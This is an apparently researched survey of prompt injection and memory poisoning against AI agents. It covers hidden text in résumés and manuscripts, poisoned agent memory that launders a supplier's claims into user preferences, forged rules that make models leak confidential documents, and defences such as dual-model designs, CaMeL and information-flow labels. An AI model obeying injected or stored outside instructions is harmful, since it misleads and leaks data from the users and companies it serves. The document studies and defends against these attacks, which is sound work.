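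Zhang and colleagues tested three general-purpose injection detectors on a sample of 10,000 résumés. Two found only 5% and 7% of the résumés with hidden text. The third found 87%, but less than 1% of its alarms were correct. A list of skills reads the same whether it is hidden or visible, so hidden skills are hard to detect from the extracted text alone. Comparing that text with the page as a person would see it reveals what was hidden.

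Some researchers have used the same trick on reviewers. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) identified 18 manuscripts on the preprint server arXiv with hidden instructions to AI reviewers, all of them favourable to the authors. ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, treats this as scientific misconduct in its *Publication Ethics* rules, and found a handful of cases among the papers it had accepted for 2025. It had forbidden reviewers to write their reviews with language models, but held that the ban did not excuse hidden instructions, just as an author may not offer a bribe to a reviewer who isn't supposed to take one.

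Some reviewers still use AI to read papers despite such bans. In 2026 the conference rejected 497 papers connected to 398 reviewers who had broken its rules on language models, as Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*.

One author defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who use AI against the rules. Lin finds this hard to believe, because a real trap wouldn't need to ask for praise. ICML accepts hidden prompts meant to detect AI reviewing, so it objects to attempts to get a favourable review, not to hidden text as such.

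### Where injection ends

Injection is harder to distinguish from persuasion when the text isn't hidden. In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) revised research papers to raise their scores from AI reviewers, leaving the methods, results, figures and proofs unchanged. Their system rewrote parts such as the abstract and discussion, then used the reviewer's feedback to revise again, for up to eight rounds. Scores rose by an average of 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. The reviewers were Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5-mini, all from 2025. The revisions are persuasion, though a program tailored them to a particular reviewer's weaknesses. A human reviewer would have seen every word, and Yang and colleagues note that the revisions broke no current conference policy.

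*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compares persuasion with injected instructions. Models ranked ten equally qualified candidates after one sentence was added to a single résumé. The sentence either praised the candidate or instructed the model to prefer them. With DeepSeek-V3.2, praise raised the candidate by an average of 4.2 places and the instruction by 4.1. With GPT-4o-mini, an older and smaller model, the gains were 0.6 and 2.4. Even with a perfect filter for instructions, a candidate could therefore have gained about as much on DeepSeek by using praise.

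Baxi and colleagues conclude that these sentences work less well on average when candidates differ in quality. Their results for DeepSeek with an explicit instruction don't fit this conclusion well. In a pool where half the candidates had ten years' experience and half had five, the instruction raised a less experienced candidate by 6.5 places. If the less experienced candidates would normally rank sixth to tenth, that increase puts one of them near the top.

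Purchasing agents can be vulnerable to sales tactics too. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) tested appeals to authority, popularity and fear of loss alongside prompt injection, and found that some models paid manipulative sellers more whether the sellers used these appeals or injection. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) expresses the effect of a seller's wording as an equivalent difference in price. By that measure, the supplier quoting 10,400 beats the cheapest quote on otherwise equal terms only if its wording is worth more than 1,200.

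*SCI-Defense* (2026) tries to separate information from pressure by having a language model score product descriptions for manipulation. A single, plainly stated certification scores low, while many endorsements together score high. But honest advertisers also use many endorsements, and a seller can mislead without any pressure. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out that defences that separate instructions from data are ineffective against true evidence selected to mislead.

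Provenance, the record of where text came from, can expose a false record. If the software knows that the whole document came from the 10,400 supplier, a passage that looks like an email from a competitor is a forgery. But provenance doesn't separate an instruction from a sales pitch, because both can come from the same supplier in the same document. It also can't establish whether a claim is true, such as the delivery date in an authentic quote.

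The company would probably do better to decide which claims to accept from each source. It can accept the 10,400 supplier's own price because it can hold the supplier to the offer. It should treat the supplier's claims about its own reliability as evidence from an interested party, and ignore what the supplier says about a competitor's price or how to rank the bids. The company can apply these limits without deciding whether a given sentence is an injection or an advertisement.

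### Making the decision harder to steer

For the purchasing assistant, this could mean dividing the comparison into steps:

1. A separate model session reads each supplier's document and fills in fixed fields for price and delivery time. Ordinary software attaches the supplier's name, taken from the mail system's own record.
2. The software checks that each value is a number and appears in that supplier's document.
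3. The software ranks the offers by a rule that the company chose before opening them.

The supplier's remark about late deliveries now has no field to go in, and because the model reads each document separately, the supplier's document can't supply a competitor's price. The model can still extract a wrong value. For example, it might confuse a supplier's list price with its final one. When Choi and colleagues tested a design in which one model reads outside text and passes extracted values to another, 25.0% of their attacks still succeeded.

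A fixed rule also makes it possible to calculate how much a lie could achieve. Suppose the company adds 40 to an offer for each day of delivery time:

| Quote | Promised delivery | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 9,200 | 20 days | 10,000 |
| 9,800 | 10 days | 10,200 |
| 10,400 | 5 days | 10,600 |

The most expensive supplier can't win by lying about delivery, because even promising same-day delivery would leave its score at 10,400. The supplier at 9,800 could win by promising delivery in four days, for a score of 9,960. The company can guard against that by making the delivery date a term of the contract.

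No simple rule covers everything a buyer cares about. The company can check claims about quality or reliability against sources that the supplier doesn't control, such as its own delivery records or the body that issued a certificate. A second model reading the same documents isn't an independent source, and neither are several websites with the same owner. Checking facts also isn't always enough. In the trials by Wang and colleagues, the assistant could argue for the seller's option with true statements about the option and the user, so the user needed an equally careful case for the other two options.

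Human review works only if the reviewer can see more than the assistant's account. The coding agents requested the user's approval before merging unread code, but the reasoning they displayed was based on the false record. Claude in Chrome's request for permission to click didn't identify the element or give a reason. The purchasing manager should therefore see the three original quotes, with the real senders, next to the recommendation. Software can also compare the text the model received with text recognised from an image of the page, as Lin recommends for manuscripts, and warn the manager about any hidden text.

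Narisetty and colleagues warn that people who have to approve too many actions become inattentive. The company could ask for a closer look only when the top offers are so close that a small push can change the outcome, or when the assistant disagrees with the fixed rule, as it does here by recommending the offer that the rule ranks last. The manager might still choose that offer, perhaps after phoning the two cheaper suppliers and learning that neither can deliver on time.

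## Instructions that persist in an agent's memory

A manager who sees the original quotes can catch a biased recommendation, but the bias may come from a document the assistant read months earlier. Suppose that in March the supplier quoting 9,800 sends a document that calls the supplier the company's preferred source for repeat orders, and the assistant copies this into its notes. In June an employee asks for new quotes on the same goods. The June documents contain no instructions, but the assistant consults its notes and recommends the same supplier, saying that the company prefers it.

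Security researchers call this memory poisoning. The attacker has to reach the agent only once, and can be long gone when the stored text takes effect. For the attack to work, though, four things have to happen:

1. The agent writes the content to memory.
2. The content survives later summarising and merging.
3. A later session retrieves it.
4. The model acts on it.

If each step had a 50% chance of following the one before, the whole attack would succeed one time in sixteen. A high success rate for the first step is therefore weak evidence of later harm. But once a note is stored, each later session is another chance for the last two steps to occur.

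### What agents store and how it gets there

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three types of long-term memory. Factual memory holds statements about the user or their surroundings, such as a supplier's payment terms. Experience memory records what the agent did before and how it turned out. Procedural memory holds instructions for doing a task again, such as the steps for collecting and comparing quotes. An attacker gains most from procedural memory, because the agent carries out stored procedures but only uses stored facts to inform its reasoning.

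Their paper, which appeared in June 2026, also identifies four channels through which text gets into memory:

| Channel | What starts the write | What determines the content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | Text that tells the agent to remember something | The command | A supplier's document contains an instruction to record a preference |
| Standing retention policy | Anything the agent reads, if its system prompt tells it to save useful information | The model's judgement of what is useful | The assistant notes a supplier's claim that deposits are normal in this trade |
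| Compaction | The context reaches a size limit, or the session ends | The summarising prompt and the model | A claim that appears in several documents ends up in the summary |
| Experience turned into a procedure | The agent completes a new kind of task or recovers from an error | The model's judgement of what is worth reusing | After paying one supplier's deposit, the assistant makes deposits a step in getting quotes |

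Only the first channel requires text that looks like an instruction. In the other three, the model decides what to keep, often under a vague policy such as saving whatever seems important. Dash and colleagues found that agents typically store the entry without checking that decision.

Some agents also revise their procedures after each use, which can entrench a bad step. If the deposit payment goes through without an error, the agent may treat the step as proven and add later steps that depend on it.

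### How a supplier's claim becomes the company's preference

When the assistant opens the supplier's document, the program can identify the text as coming from outside. The text's origin is easily lost when the model writes a note, because the note is in the model's own words and many memory systems don't record what the model was reading at the time. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) describes this as laundering, in which the agent's summary hides the outside origin, so a later check of the note finds nothing wrong.

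In the purchasing example, the supplier's description of itself becomes a note that the company prefers this supplier. The memory system may then merge it with a genuine note recording an employee's request for suppliers who deliver within ten days. By June the assistant has a single entry about the company's preferences, half of it written by the supplier. The entry looks like a user preference, which an assistant is supposed to respect, and it contains no command for the model to resist.

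In *Ask, Forget, Repair*, Motwani (2026) tested how much this rewriting matters by simulating a back-office assistant over 60 sessions and planting false or hostile items in some of the documents it read. One simple defence filtered new entries by keyword, and another deleted old tool output stored word for word. Neither changed the results for any of the six models, because the entries that persisted were the models' own notes.

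Saving text to memory can also give it more authority. Cisco found that one version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loaded the first 200 lines of its memory files into the system prompt, which holds the agent's basic instructions. Models are trained to give little authority to text in tool results, but if the agent saved that text to memory, it could appear in the system prompt in a later session.

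### The same model in two agents

Dash and colleagues built a benchmark, MPBench, to test whether poisoned content gets into an agent's memory and whether it later changes the agent's behaviour. It has 3,240 test cases covering work such as email, web browsing and running code. They ran one model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, in two agents, OpenClaw and Nous Research's HERMES. In each case the agent did a task that exposed it to the attacker's text. A separate model then checked whether the agent's memory contained the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. The researchers then opened a new session with a related request and looked for a change in behaviour.

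The agents stored the poisoned content in 34.25% of cases on OpenClaw and 66.67% on HERMES. Where they had stored it, it changed later behaviour in 17.40% and 64.70% of cases. These are averages over very different kinds of attack:

| Kind of attack | OpenClaw: stored | OpenClaw: took effect once stored | HERMES: stored | HERMES: took effect once stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
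| Command that depends on the user's reply | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Repeated claim that survives compaction | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
| False record of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Extra step in a procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |

The chance that the whole chain succeeds is about 5% on OpenClaw and 43% on HERMES, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each kind of attack and averaging the results.

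Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the software around it. HERMES has a more permissive policy on what to save, and it compacts its memory at only 2,200 characters, so it writes more often. It also loads all its stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. The write policy mainly affects the first rate, which was about twice as high on HERMES. Automatic loading mainly affects the second, which was nearly four times as high, so on these figures it did more harm than the write policy.

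The rates may not carry over to other systems. GPT-OSS-120B is an open model from 2025. In the email, Slack and web cases, the researchers put the attacker's text directly into the prompt, labelled as untrusted, instead of having the agent fetch it.

Detectors built for ordinary prompt injection caught only some of the memory-poisoning attacks. The best unmodified detector, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of them and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless content. It caught 84.44% of attacks with recognisable commands or patterns, but only 42.50% of attacks that resembled ordinary facts, records or procedures. Adapting it to memory poisoning lowered its overall detection rate to 61.60%.

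### Stored, retrieved and acted on

MPBench checked one later session per case. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in November, followed the injected text through long sequences of tasks and compared five memory systems. In each of its 155 sequences, called trajectories, every task is a new session, and only memory and the state of the simulated workplace carry over. The researchers added the attacker's text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary work.

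The table shows results for GPT-5.6 Luna with ordinary payloads, on the 93 trajectories that stay within one domain, such as banking or travel:

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later tasks that retrieved it | Later tasks in which the agent acted on it | Runs with at least one such task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
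| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 24.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 14.5% |

Four of the systems stored some version of the text almost every time, so they would look equally vulnerable if judged only by storage rates. Graphiti differs from the others at retrieval. It keeps fairly complete records of each session but returns short facts about how things are related, and in one banking run the attacker's text was in the record but not in the facts it returned. Mem0 uses a model to extract facts before storing anything, which probably explains why it stored the text less often. When a system retrieved the text, the agent acted on it about a quarter of the time, though with Mem0 the rate was 14%.

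On Letta, the agent acted on the injected text in 15.3% of later tasks and 16.7% of runs. The two rates are close because nearly every later task in an affected run was affected. Runs averaged 7.6 tasks after the first, so an affected run on Letta had about seven affected tasks, compared with three or four on A-MEM. For a company, Letta's pattern means fewer incidents but a much longer clean-up after each one.

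The injected text also spread to new memories. When an agent acts on a poisoned memory, the system may store an account of what it did, which becomes a second poisoned memory. Some later sessions on every system retrieved these newer entries, which appeared in 18% to 40% of the sessions that retrieved any poisoned content.

Refined payloads did more on all five systems, affecting between 30.1% and 71.0% of runs.

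The attack was less effective in runs where memory already held about 48 ordinary conversations. These runs mixed tasks from all four domains. The agent retrieved the attacker's text less often, and later acted on it less often, than in mixed runs without that history, because the text had to compete with many more entries. The agent acted on it in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and never did with Letta. Still, 45.2% of the runs on Memora had at least one affected task. A new assistant may be easier to poison than one with a year of notes, and tests that start from an empty memory will tend to overstate the risk to the older one.

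### Waiting for the right request

In *Hidden in Memory* (May 2026), Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues studied what they call sleeper memory poisoning, in which an attacker plants false memories about the user that have no effect until a relevant request comes up. They hid attacks in documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, and tested six models from early 2026.

When the models managed their own memory, refined payloads caused Claude Sonnet 4.6 to store false memories about preferences and beliefs in 64.2% of cases, and GPT-5.5 in 99.8%. A simpler payload from earlier work succeeded in 0% of cases with Sonnet and 4.2% with GPT-5.5, so the highest figures apply to a well-prepared attacker. Sonnet stored far fewer of the memories meant to influence its use of tools, only 6.5% even with refined payloads.

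The effect of a false memory depended on whether the request was related to it. When a separate model chose which memories to load, it loaded the false memory for 90–98% of related requests and 3–18% of unrelated ones. Once a false memory was in the context of a related agent task, the models acted on it in 60–89% of cases. From hostile document to changed behaviour, attacks on agent tasks succeeded 3.0–66.0% of the time for related requests and at most 5.0% for unrelated ones. An employee who opens a suspicious document and then tries a few everyday requests could easily conclude that the assistant is unaffected.

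A model can also look safe because a test never gives it the chance to do harm. Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, tested 29 hosted models and measured separately whether they stored an injected instruction and whether they acted on it. In a simulated office, the user asked the agent to find the company's compliance rules and save them. One of the documents was a forgery that required outgoing email to be copied to an outside address. In a later session, the user asked the agent to draft a status email. Eighteen of the models sent the attacker a confidential document in at least one of their runs.

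GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 never leaked the document in 40 runs each. The rule was already stored in memory during those runs, but the models sent almost no email because the user had asked only for a draft. When Leong changed the request so that the user supplied the content and asked the agent to send it, the three models leaked the document in 20, 5 and 6 of 20 runs respectively.

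### Advertisers and altered instruction files

The best-documented attempts at memory poisoning outside the laboratory come from marketing. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were putting hidden instructions behind "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the visitor's assistant with a prefilled request to write a summary and remember the company as a trusted or preferred source.

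Over 60 days, Microsoft found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. Freely available tools for building the buttons were marketed as a way to get cited in AI answers.

Microsoft didn't establish how many of these attempts led an assistant to store the instruction or later favour the company. It says that success varied by assistant and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier. The attempts still show that ordinary companies see a commercial reason to plant such instructions. A supplier that would never try to steal a rival's quote might well add such a button to its website.

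Coding agents also have lasting memory in the form of standing instruction files, which they read when they start work. Users and developers normally write these files, so the agent gives them a lot of weight. In November 2026 the security company Check Point published an analysis of Haiou, a package that people install to jailbreak OpenAI's Codex. Drimel (2026) explains in *Hidden AI instructions could create a new enterprise security risk* that Haiou also rewrites Codex's global instructions, so that Codex answers a simple greeting with an advertisement for a service that gives access to AI models.

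This text came from a package the user installed, not from something Codex read while working, so the case is closer to adware bundled with free software than to indirect prompt injection. Check Point saw no data theft and had no evidence that the advertised service was malicious. But the advertisement needs only a few sentences in a text file, which antivirus software has little reason to flag, and similar sentences could bias technical advice much less visibly. Haiou's developer had apparently also targeted Claude Code, which identified the injection and refused to follow it in Check Point's tests.

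Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, from October 2026, describes a more hostile case. The company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an instruction file in the Downloads folder that nobody remembered putting there. Forever Security showed that a website could have placed the file without the user's approval, and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code, but how the original file arrived is unknown. This is a single incident, reported by a company that sells protection against such attacks. Still, the weakness it describes is plausible. The agent trusts a file because of its name and location, and an outsider may control both in a Downloads folder.

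### Deciding what to store

The simplest protection is to restrict what the assistant can write to memory. The purchasing company could let it store preferences only when an employee states them, and save only fixed fields, such as a promised delivery date, from suppliers' documents. The assistant would then not store the supplier's remark about repeat orders. MPBench gives some support for this approach, since the more conservative OpenClaw stored far fewer plausible false facts than HERMES did.

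Models that are cautious about what they store also leave out information the user needs. In Motwani's experiment, Claude Haiku 5.5 stored only 6% of the planted items, the lowest share of any model. But it also stored only three of eight genuine bank accounts that suppliers had sent, and GPT-6 Luna stored none. With no attacker present and no added defence, these two models failed to find a detail they needed in 4–5% of requests. Leaving out bank accounts may be worthwhile, because a company should confirm a change of account by phone anyway, but there is less reason to leave out a supplier's holiday dates.

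Screening each entry could let an agent save more while keeping dangerous entries out, but false statements give a screen little to detect. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tested a filter that catches 83% of indirect prompt injections, and the filter rejected none of 360 false memories. Models have a similar weakness. The five hosted models in Motwani's experiment saved something from 12% of the planted documents worded as blunt orders and from 53% of those that stated the same kind of thing plainly.

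*MemPoison* (2026) adds that checking memory entries one at a time misses harm that appears only when they combine. One note might state that repeat orders don't need a comparison, and another that this month's purchase is a repeat order. Neither is alarming alone, but together they lead the agent to skip the comparison.

### What source records cost

Even if nobody can tell from a note's content whether it is false, the system can record where the note came from. This source tracking helps only if the record survives each time the agent rewrites or merges its notes, and if the system then uses that record.

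*Utility Under Attack* reports that lowering the rank of outside entries in search results did no better than having no defence. The researchers found no workable setting for their scoring formula. Once a trusted entry on a similar subject was available, the formula effectively excluded the outside one.

Motwani compared two stronger options. In the first, the model sees a label giving each memory's source and whether it is trusted, but nothing forces the model to respect the label. The table shows how often planted items later caused a wrong action and, from separate runs with no attacker, how many requests the assistant completed correctly without involving the user.

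| Model | Attacks succeeded: no defence | Attacks succeeded: labels shown | Completed unaided: no defence | Completed unaided: labels shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 100% | 93% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 100% | 75% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 98% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 100% | 70% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 89% | 75% |

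Labels were almost enough to stop four of the six models from using untrusted memories. The other two often used them when no trusted entry was available, but all six used the trusted entry when both kinds were available.

In the second option, the software enforces the labels. It never merges trusted and untrusted entries, and if an action would rely on an untrusted value, it first shows the user the value and its source. If the user approves, the value becomes trusted. No planted item succeeded on five of the models. On Llama, 4.7% of them succeeded, all because the simulated user, who accepted one bad request in ten, had approved them.

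With enforcement, all six models completed 86% of requests unaided, and four of them did better than with unenforced labels. This is because, without enforcement, merging a user's statement with a supplier's made the whole memory entry untrusted, so the models that respected labels kept asking for things the user had already told them. Most of the interruptions that remain with enforcement come from asking once about each genuine fact that arrives from outside, which seems reasonable for an assistant that pays invoices.

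The experiment used simple attacks that didn't adapt to the defence, and a simulated user who never rejected a correct value. The defence could have greater drawbacks in real use. Motwani cites another study in which filtering memories by source cut legitimate actions from 93% to 53%.

*The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) gives a lower estimate, based on running four memory defences on harmless conversations. None caused a detectable loss of accuracy, and all four together used 4.5% more tokens. But the source check had nothing to block, because it blocked only text from someone other than the user and the conversations contained none. The experiment is more informative about another defence, in which a model reviewed each retrieved memory and dropped any it flagged as untrustworthy. This defence withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 dropped memories found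 good grounds for suspicion in only two.

Source records also depend on the program identifying the source correctly. The "Summarize with AI" buttons deliver their instruction as the user's prompt, so a simple system would mark the resulting memory as a statement by the user and trust it. But the program can detect that a link supplied the text, so it could treat the prompt as coming from the website until the user confirms the part about memory.

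### Expiry, review and deletion

Making memory entries expire limits how long a false note can do harm. In Motwani's experiment, untrusted entries expired after 20 sessions unless the user had confirmed them. This also removes true entries that the user hasn't confirmed, and it doesn't stop the agent from using a false note before it expires. Expiry would help most with memory systems like Letta, where the agent in the mixed MemoryDojo runs was still acting on the attacker's text in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

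Microsoft advises people to review what their assistant remembers, delete anything they don't recognise, and consider clearing the memory after clicking a questionable link. Reviewing works well for an entry that names an unfamiliar company as a trusted authority, but an employee who finds a note about a preferred supplier may assume a colleague wrote it. If the list also showed that the assistant saved the note in March while reading that supplier's document, the employee would have a reason to delete it.

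But people can't review everything. When the simulated user in Motwani's experiment approved half of the bad confirmation requests instead of a tenth, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 4.7% to 15.3%. The company could require confirmation only for notes that might affect a payment, a recipient or the choice of supplier, and let the assistant save harmless details without asking.

Deleting the note may not remove its influence. By June, the assistant might have stored a record of the March purchase as a success, or written a procedure that starts with the preferred supplier. The original document may also still be in the mailbox. Leong tested a defence that removes the agent's tool for recalling stored facts. It stopped the attack on eight of nine locally run models, but three hosted models searched the company's documents again, found the forged rule and followed it in 32.5–97.5%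 of runs.

To clean up properly, the company would have to remove the March document from everything the assistant can search, remove each note and procedure that drew on it, and then check the purchases made since. If every entry kept a record of its sources through each rewrite, software could find the affected ones. Without those records, the company might have to erase everything the assistant has stored since March, including what employees taught it.

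## Keeping untrusted text away from planning, and tracking where data came from

The March document could influence a purchase in June because the same assistant read it, wrote notes about it and later recommended a supplier. The company could divide those jobs so that the component that reads a supplier's text can't choose what happens next. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) states the principle behind such designs: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger an action with harmful side effects.

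An agent can follow this principle without recognising any attacks, but it has to give up some flexibility. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that an agent that can take on any task can offer reliable safety guarantees while it depends on current kinds of language model, so they look for designs that are safe for a narrower range of work.

### Six design patterns

Each of their six patterns limits what outside text can influence, and most still leave something exposed.

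| Pattern | How it works | What injected text can still do | What the agent gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, if it arrives in a result | Summarising or reacting to what an action returns |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading outside text | Change the content of a planned action | Adding a step because of something it reads |
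| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which software or another model combines with the rest | Make the answer about its own document wrong | Weighing whole documents against each other |
| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and has no tools | Make the extracted values wrong | Planning with the outside text in view |
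| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and tool-less models | Make values inside the program wrong | Handling cases the program didn't foresee |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes text from the context once it has served its purpose | Influence the steps before the deletion | Using the deleted text in later replies |

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. Under plan-then-execute, the assistant commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss before it sees any calendar entries. An instruction hidden in an entry can't add a recipient, but it can change what the email says.

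Map-reduce is stricter. If an assistant has to find this month's invoices and forward them, a separate model call checks each file and can return only yes or no. An attacker can still get a malicious file counted as an invoice, but could have done that with a fake invoice anyway. The earlier suggestion for comparing quotes, which uses a separate session for each supplier's document and a fixed ranking rule, follows this pattern.

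Context minimisation deals mainly with hostile text in the user's own message. For example, a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount. The model turns the request into a database search, and the software then deletes the customer's message, so the instruction is no longer in the model's context when it writes the reply.

### From two models to a program

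Willison proposed the dual-model design in 2023. It has three parts:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request and decides what to do. It can use tools but never sees outside text.
2. A quarantined model reads the outside text. It has no tools, so if it obeys an injected instruction, it can only return different text.
3. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer under a name, such as PRICE. The privileged model can pass that name to a tool, and the software fills in the value when the tool runs.

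The privileged model sees only names because the answer may contain the attacker's words. If that model could read the answer, the injection would reach the planner.

In 2025 Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues turned this design into a working system called CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and from these it writes a complete Python program. An interpreter runs the program and calls the quarantined model whenever a step involves outside text. The interpreter also records which data each value depends on. Before each tool call, it checks those records against a security policy, which might forbid emailing private data to anyone not entitled to read it.

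CaMeL gives an agent control-flow integrity, meaning every run stays within a plan based on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside data can affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add a branch. The guarantee covers a single agent and can fail when that agent passes outside text to another.

### The purchasing task as a program

Suppose the employee asks the assistant to compare the three quotes and send the comparison to the purchasing manager. If the cheapest offer is below 9,500, the assistant should also ask that supplier to hold it. Suppliers A, B and C have quoted 9,200, 9,800 and 10,400. The planning model, which hasn't seen any of the quotes, could write this:

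```
offers = []
for supplier in [A, B, C]:
    document = open_quote(supplier)
    price = reader_model("Extract the total price.", document, answer = number)
    offers.add(supplier, price)

best = lowest(offers)
if best.price < 9500:
    send_email(to = best.supplier, text = "Please hold your offer until Friday.")
send_email(to = purchasing_manager, text = table(offers, best))
```

The email addresses come from the company's own vendor register. B's document contains an injected instruction, and the quarantined model (`reader_model`) obeys it completely. What the instruction can achieve depends on the program:

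| What B's instruction aims for | Result |
|---|---|
| A deposit of 200 | Impossible, because the program contains no payment |
| A search of the mailbox or a note in memory | Impossible, because the program contains neither step |
| A copy of A's quote | Impossible, because the model reading B's document can't see A's, and the only message to a supplier has fixed wording |
| A higher price for A in the comparison | Impossible, because a separate call reads A's document |
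| A lower price for B in the comparison | Possible |
| No comparison at all | Possible, if the answer isn't a number and the program stops with an error |

If the quarantined model returns 9,000 for B, the program ranks B first, asks B to hold its offer and sends the manager a table with B at the top. The comparison is wrong even though every call was in the plan and every recipient is legitimate.

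A policy that requires every value in the comparison to come from a trusted source would stop the attack, but it would also block the legitimate comparison, because all three prices come from suppliers. The company therefore still needs the checks on values described earlier, such as showing the manager the original quotes.

The number format also provides some of the protection here. If the program asked for a sentence about each offer's strengths instead, B's sales pitch could reach the manager. CaMeL isn't designed to prevent this. According to Narisetty and colleagues, its stated non-goals include attacks that only change text.

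### Labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL's interpreter can check a tool call only because it records where the values came from. The general method for this is information-flow control, in which software labels each piece of data, carries the labels through every step, and checks them before an action.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, applied this method to agents in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. A label has two parts:

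label(x) = (t, R)

Here *t* is either trusted or untrusted, and *R* is the set of people who may read *x*. When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result takes the stricter value of each part:

(t₁, R₁) ⊔ (t₂, R₂) = (t, R₁ ∩ R₂), where t is trusted only if t₁ and t₂ both are

Software generally can't tell which parts of the context a model used, so FIDES gives the model's output the combined label of everything in the context. A summary of one trusted and one untrusted document is therefore untrusted, and only people who can read both documents may read it.

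Before each tool call, FIDES checks the labels against a policy, which can include two basic rules:

- **Trust.** A consequential action may go ahead only if the choice of action and all its arguments are trusted.
- **Secrecy.** Data with permitted readers *R* may go to a set of recipients *D* only if D ⊆ R, so that every recipient is a permitted reader.

An example in Microsoft's *Information-flow control* shows how the secrecy rule applies without an attacker. Alex asks an assistant to handle unanswered emails. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales figures. Alex also has an email from Marco, who isn't yet entitled to see those figures. The assistant reads both emails and drafts a reply to Marco.

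| | Readers of Priya's email | Readers of Marco's email | Permitted readers of the reply | Can the reply go to Marco? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priya wrote only to Alex | {Alex, Priya} | {Alex, Marco} | {Alex} | No |
| Priya copied Marco in | {Alex, Priya, Marco} | {Alex, Marco} | {Alex, Marco} | Yes |

The software blocks the reply in the first case even if it doesn't mention sales, because the model had read the figures when it wrote the reply.

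If the company treats incoming email as untrusted, the trust rule would block both replies. Microsoft's more lenient sample policy for chat messages allows a message if the context is trusted or if every recipient is already allowed to read the content, and otherwise asks the user. An injection could still make the assistant send a misleading message under this policy, but only to people who were already allowed to read the content used in it.

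The secrecy rule applies even to suppliers on the company's list of approved recipients. Once the assistant has read A's quote, nothing it writes may go to B, including a harmless question about delivery times.

### How FIDES keeps the context usable

A single untrusted email can block an agent's consequential actions for the rest of a session. FIDES prevents some of these blocks by hiding data from the planning model. If a tool result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to a tool or ask a quarantined model about it.

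Sometimes the planner has to know the answer. If the user asks it to add a meeting to the calendar if an email requests one, it needs to know whether the email does. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no, and a policy may then let the planner act on it, because a single yes or no can't contain an instruction. In the purchasing program, the cheapest supplier can only be one of three values, so a policy could make the same exception there. But these exceptions need limits, because twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish more than a million possibilities.

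Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. There were 152 successful attacks on an ordinary agent. FIDES with variables but no policy checks allowed 21, because nothing stopped the planner from opening the variables. With the checks on, no attack broke the policy, though AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successes. Costa and colleagues discounted such cases because the software had blocked the action, the policy allowed it, or the attack had only altered text.

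The checks also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed with no attack present:

| | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

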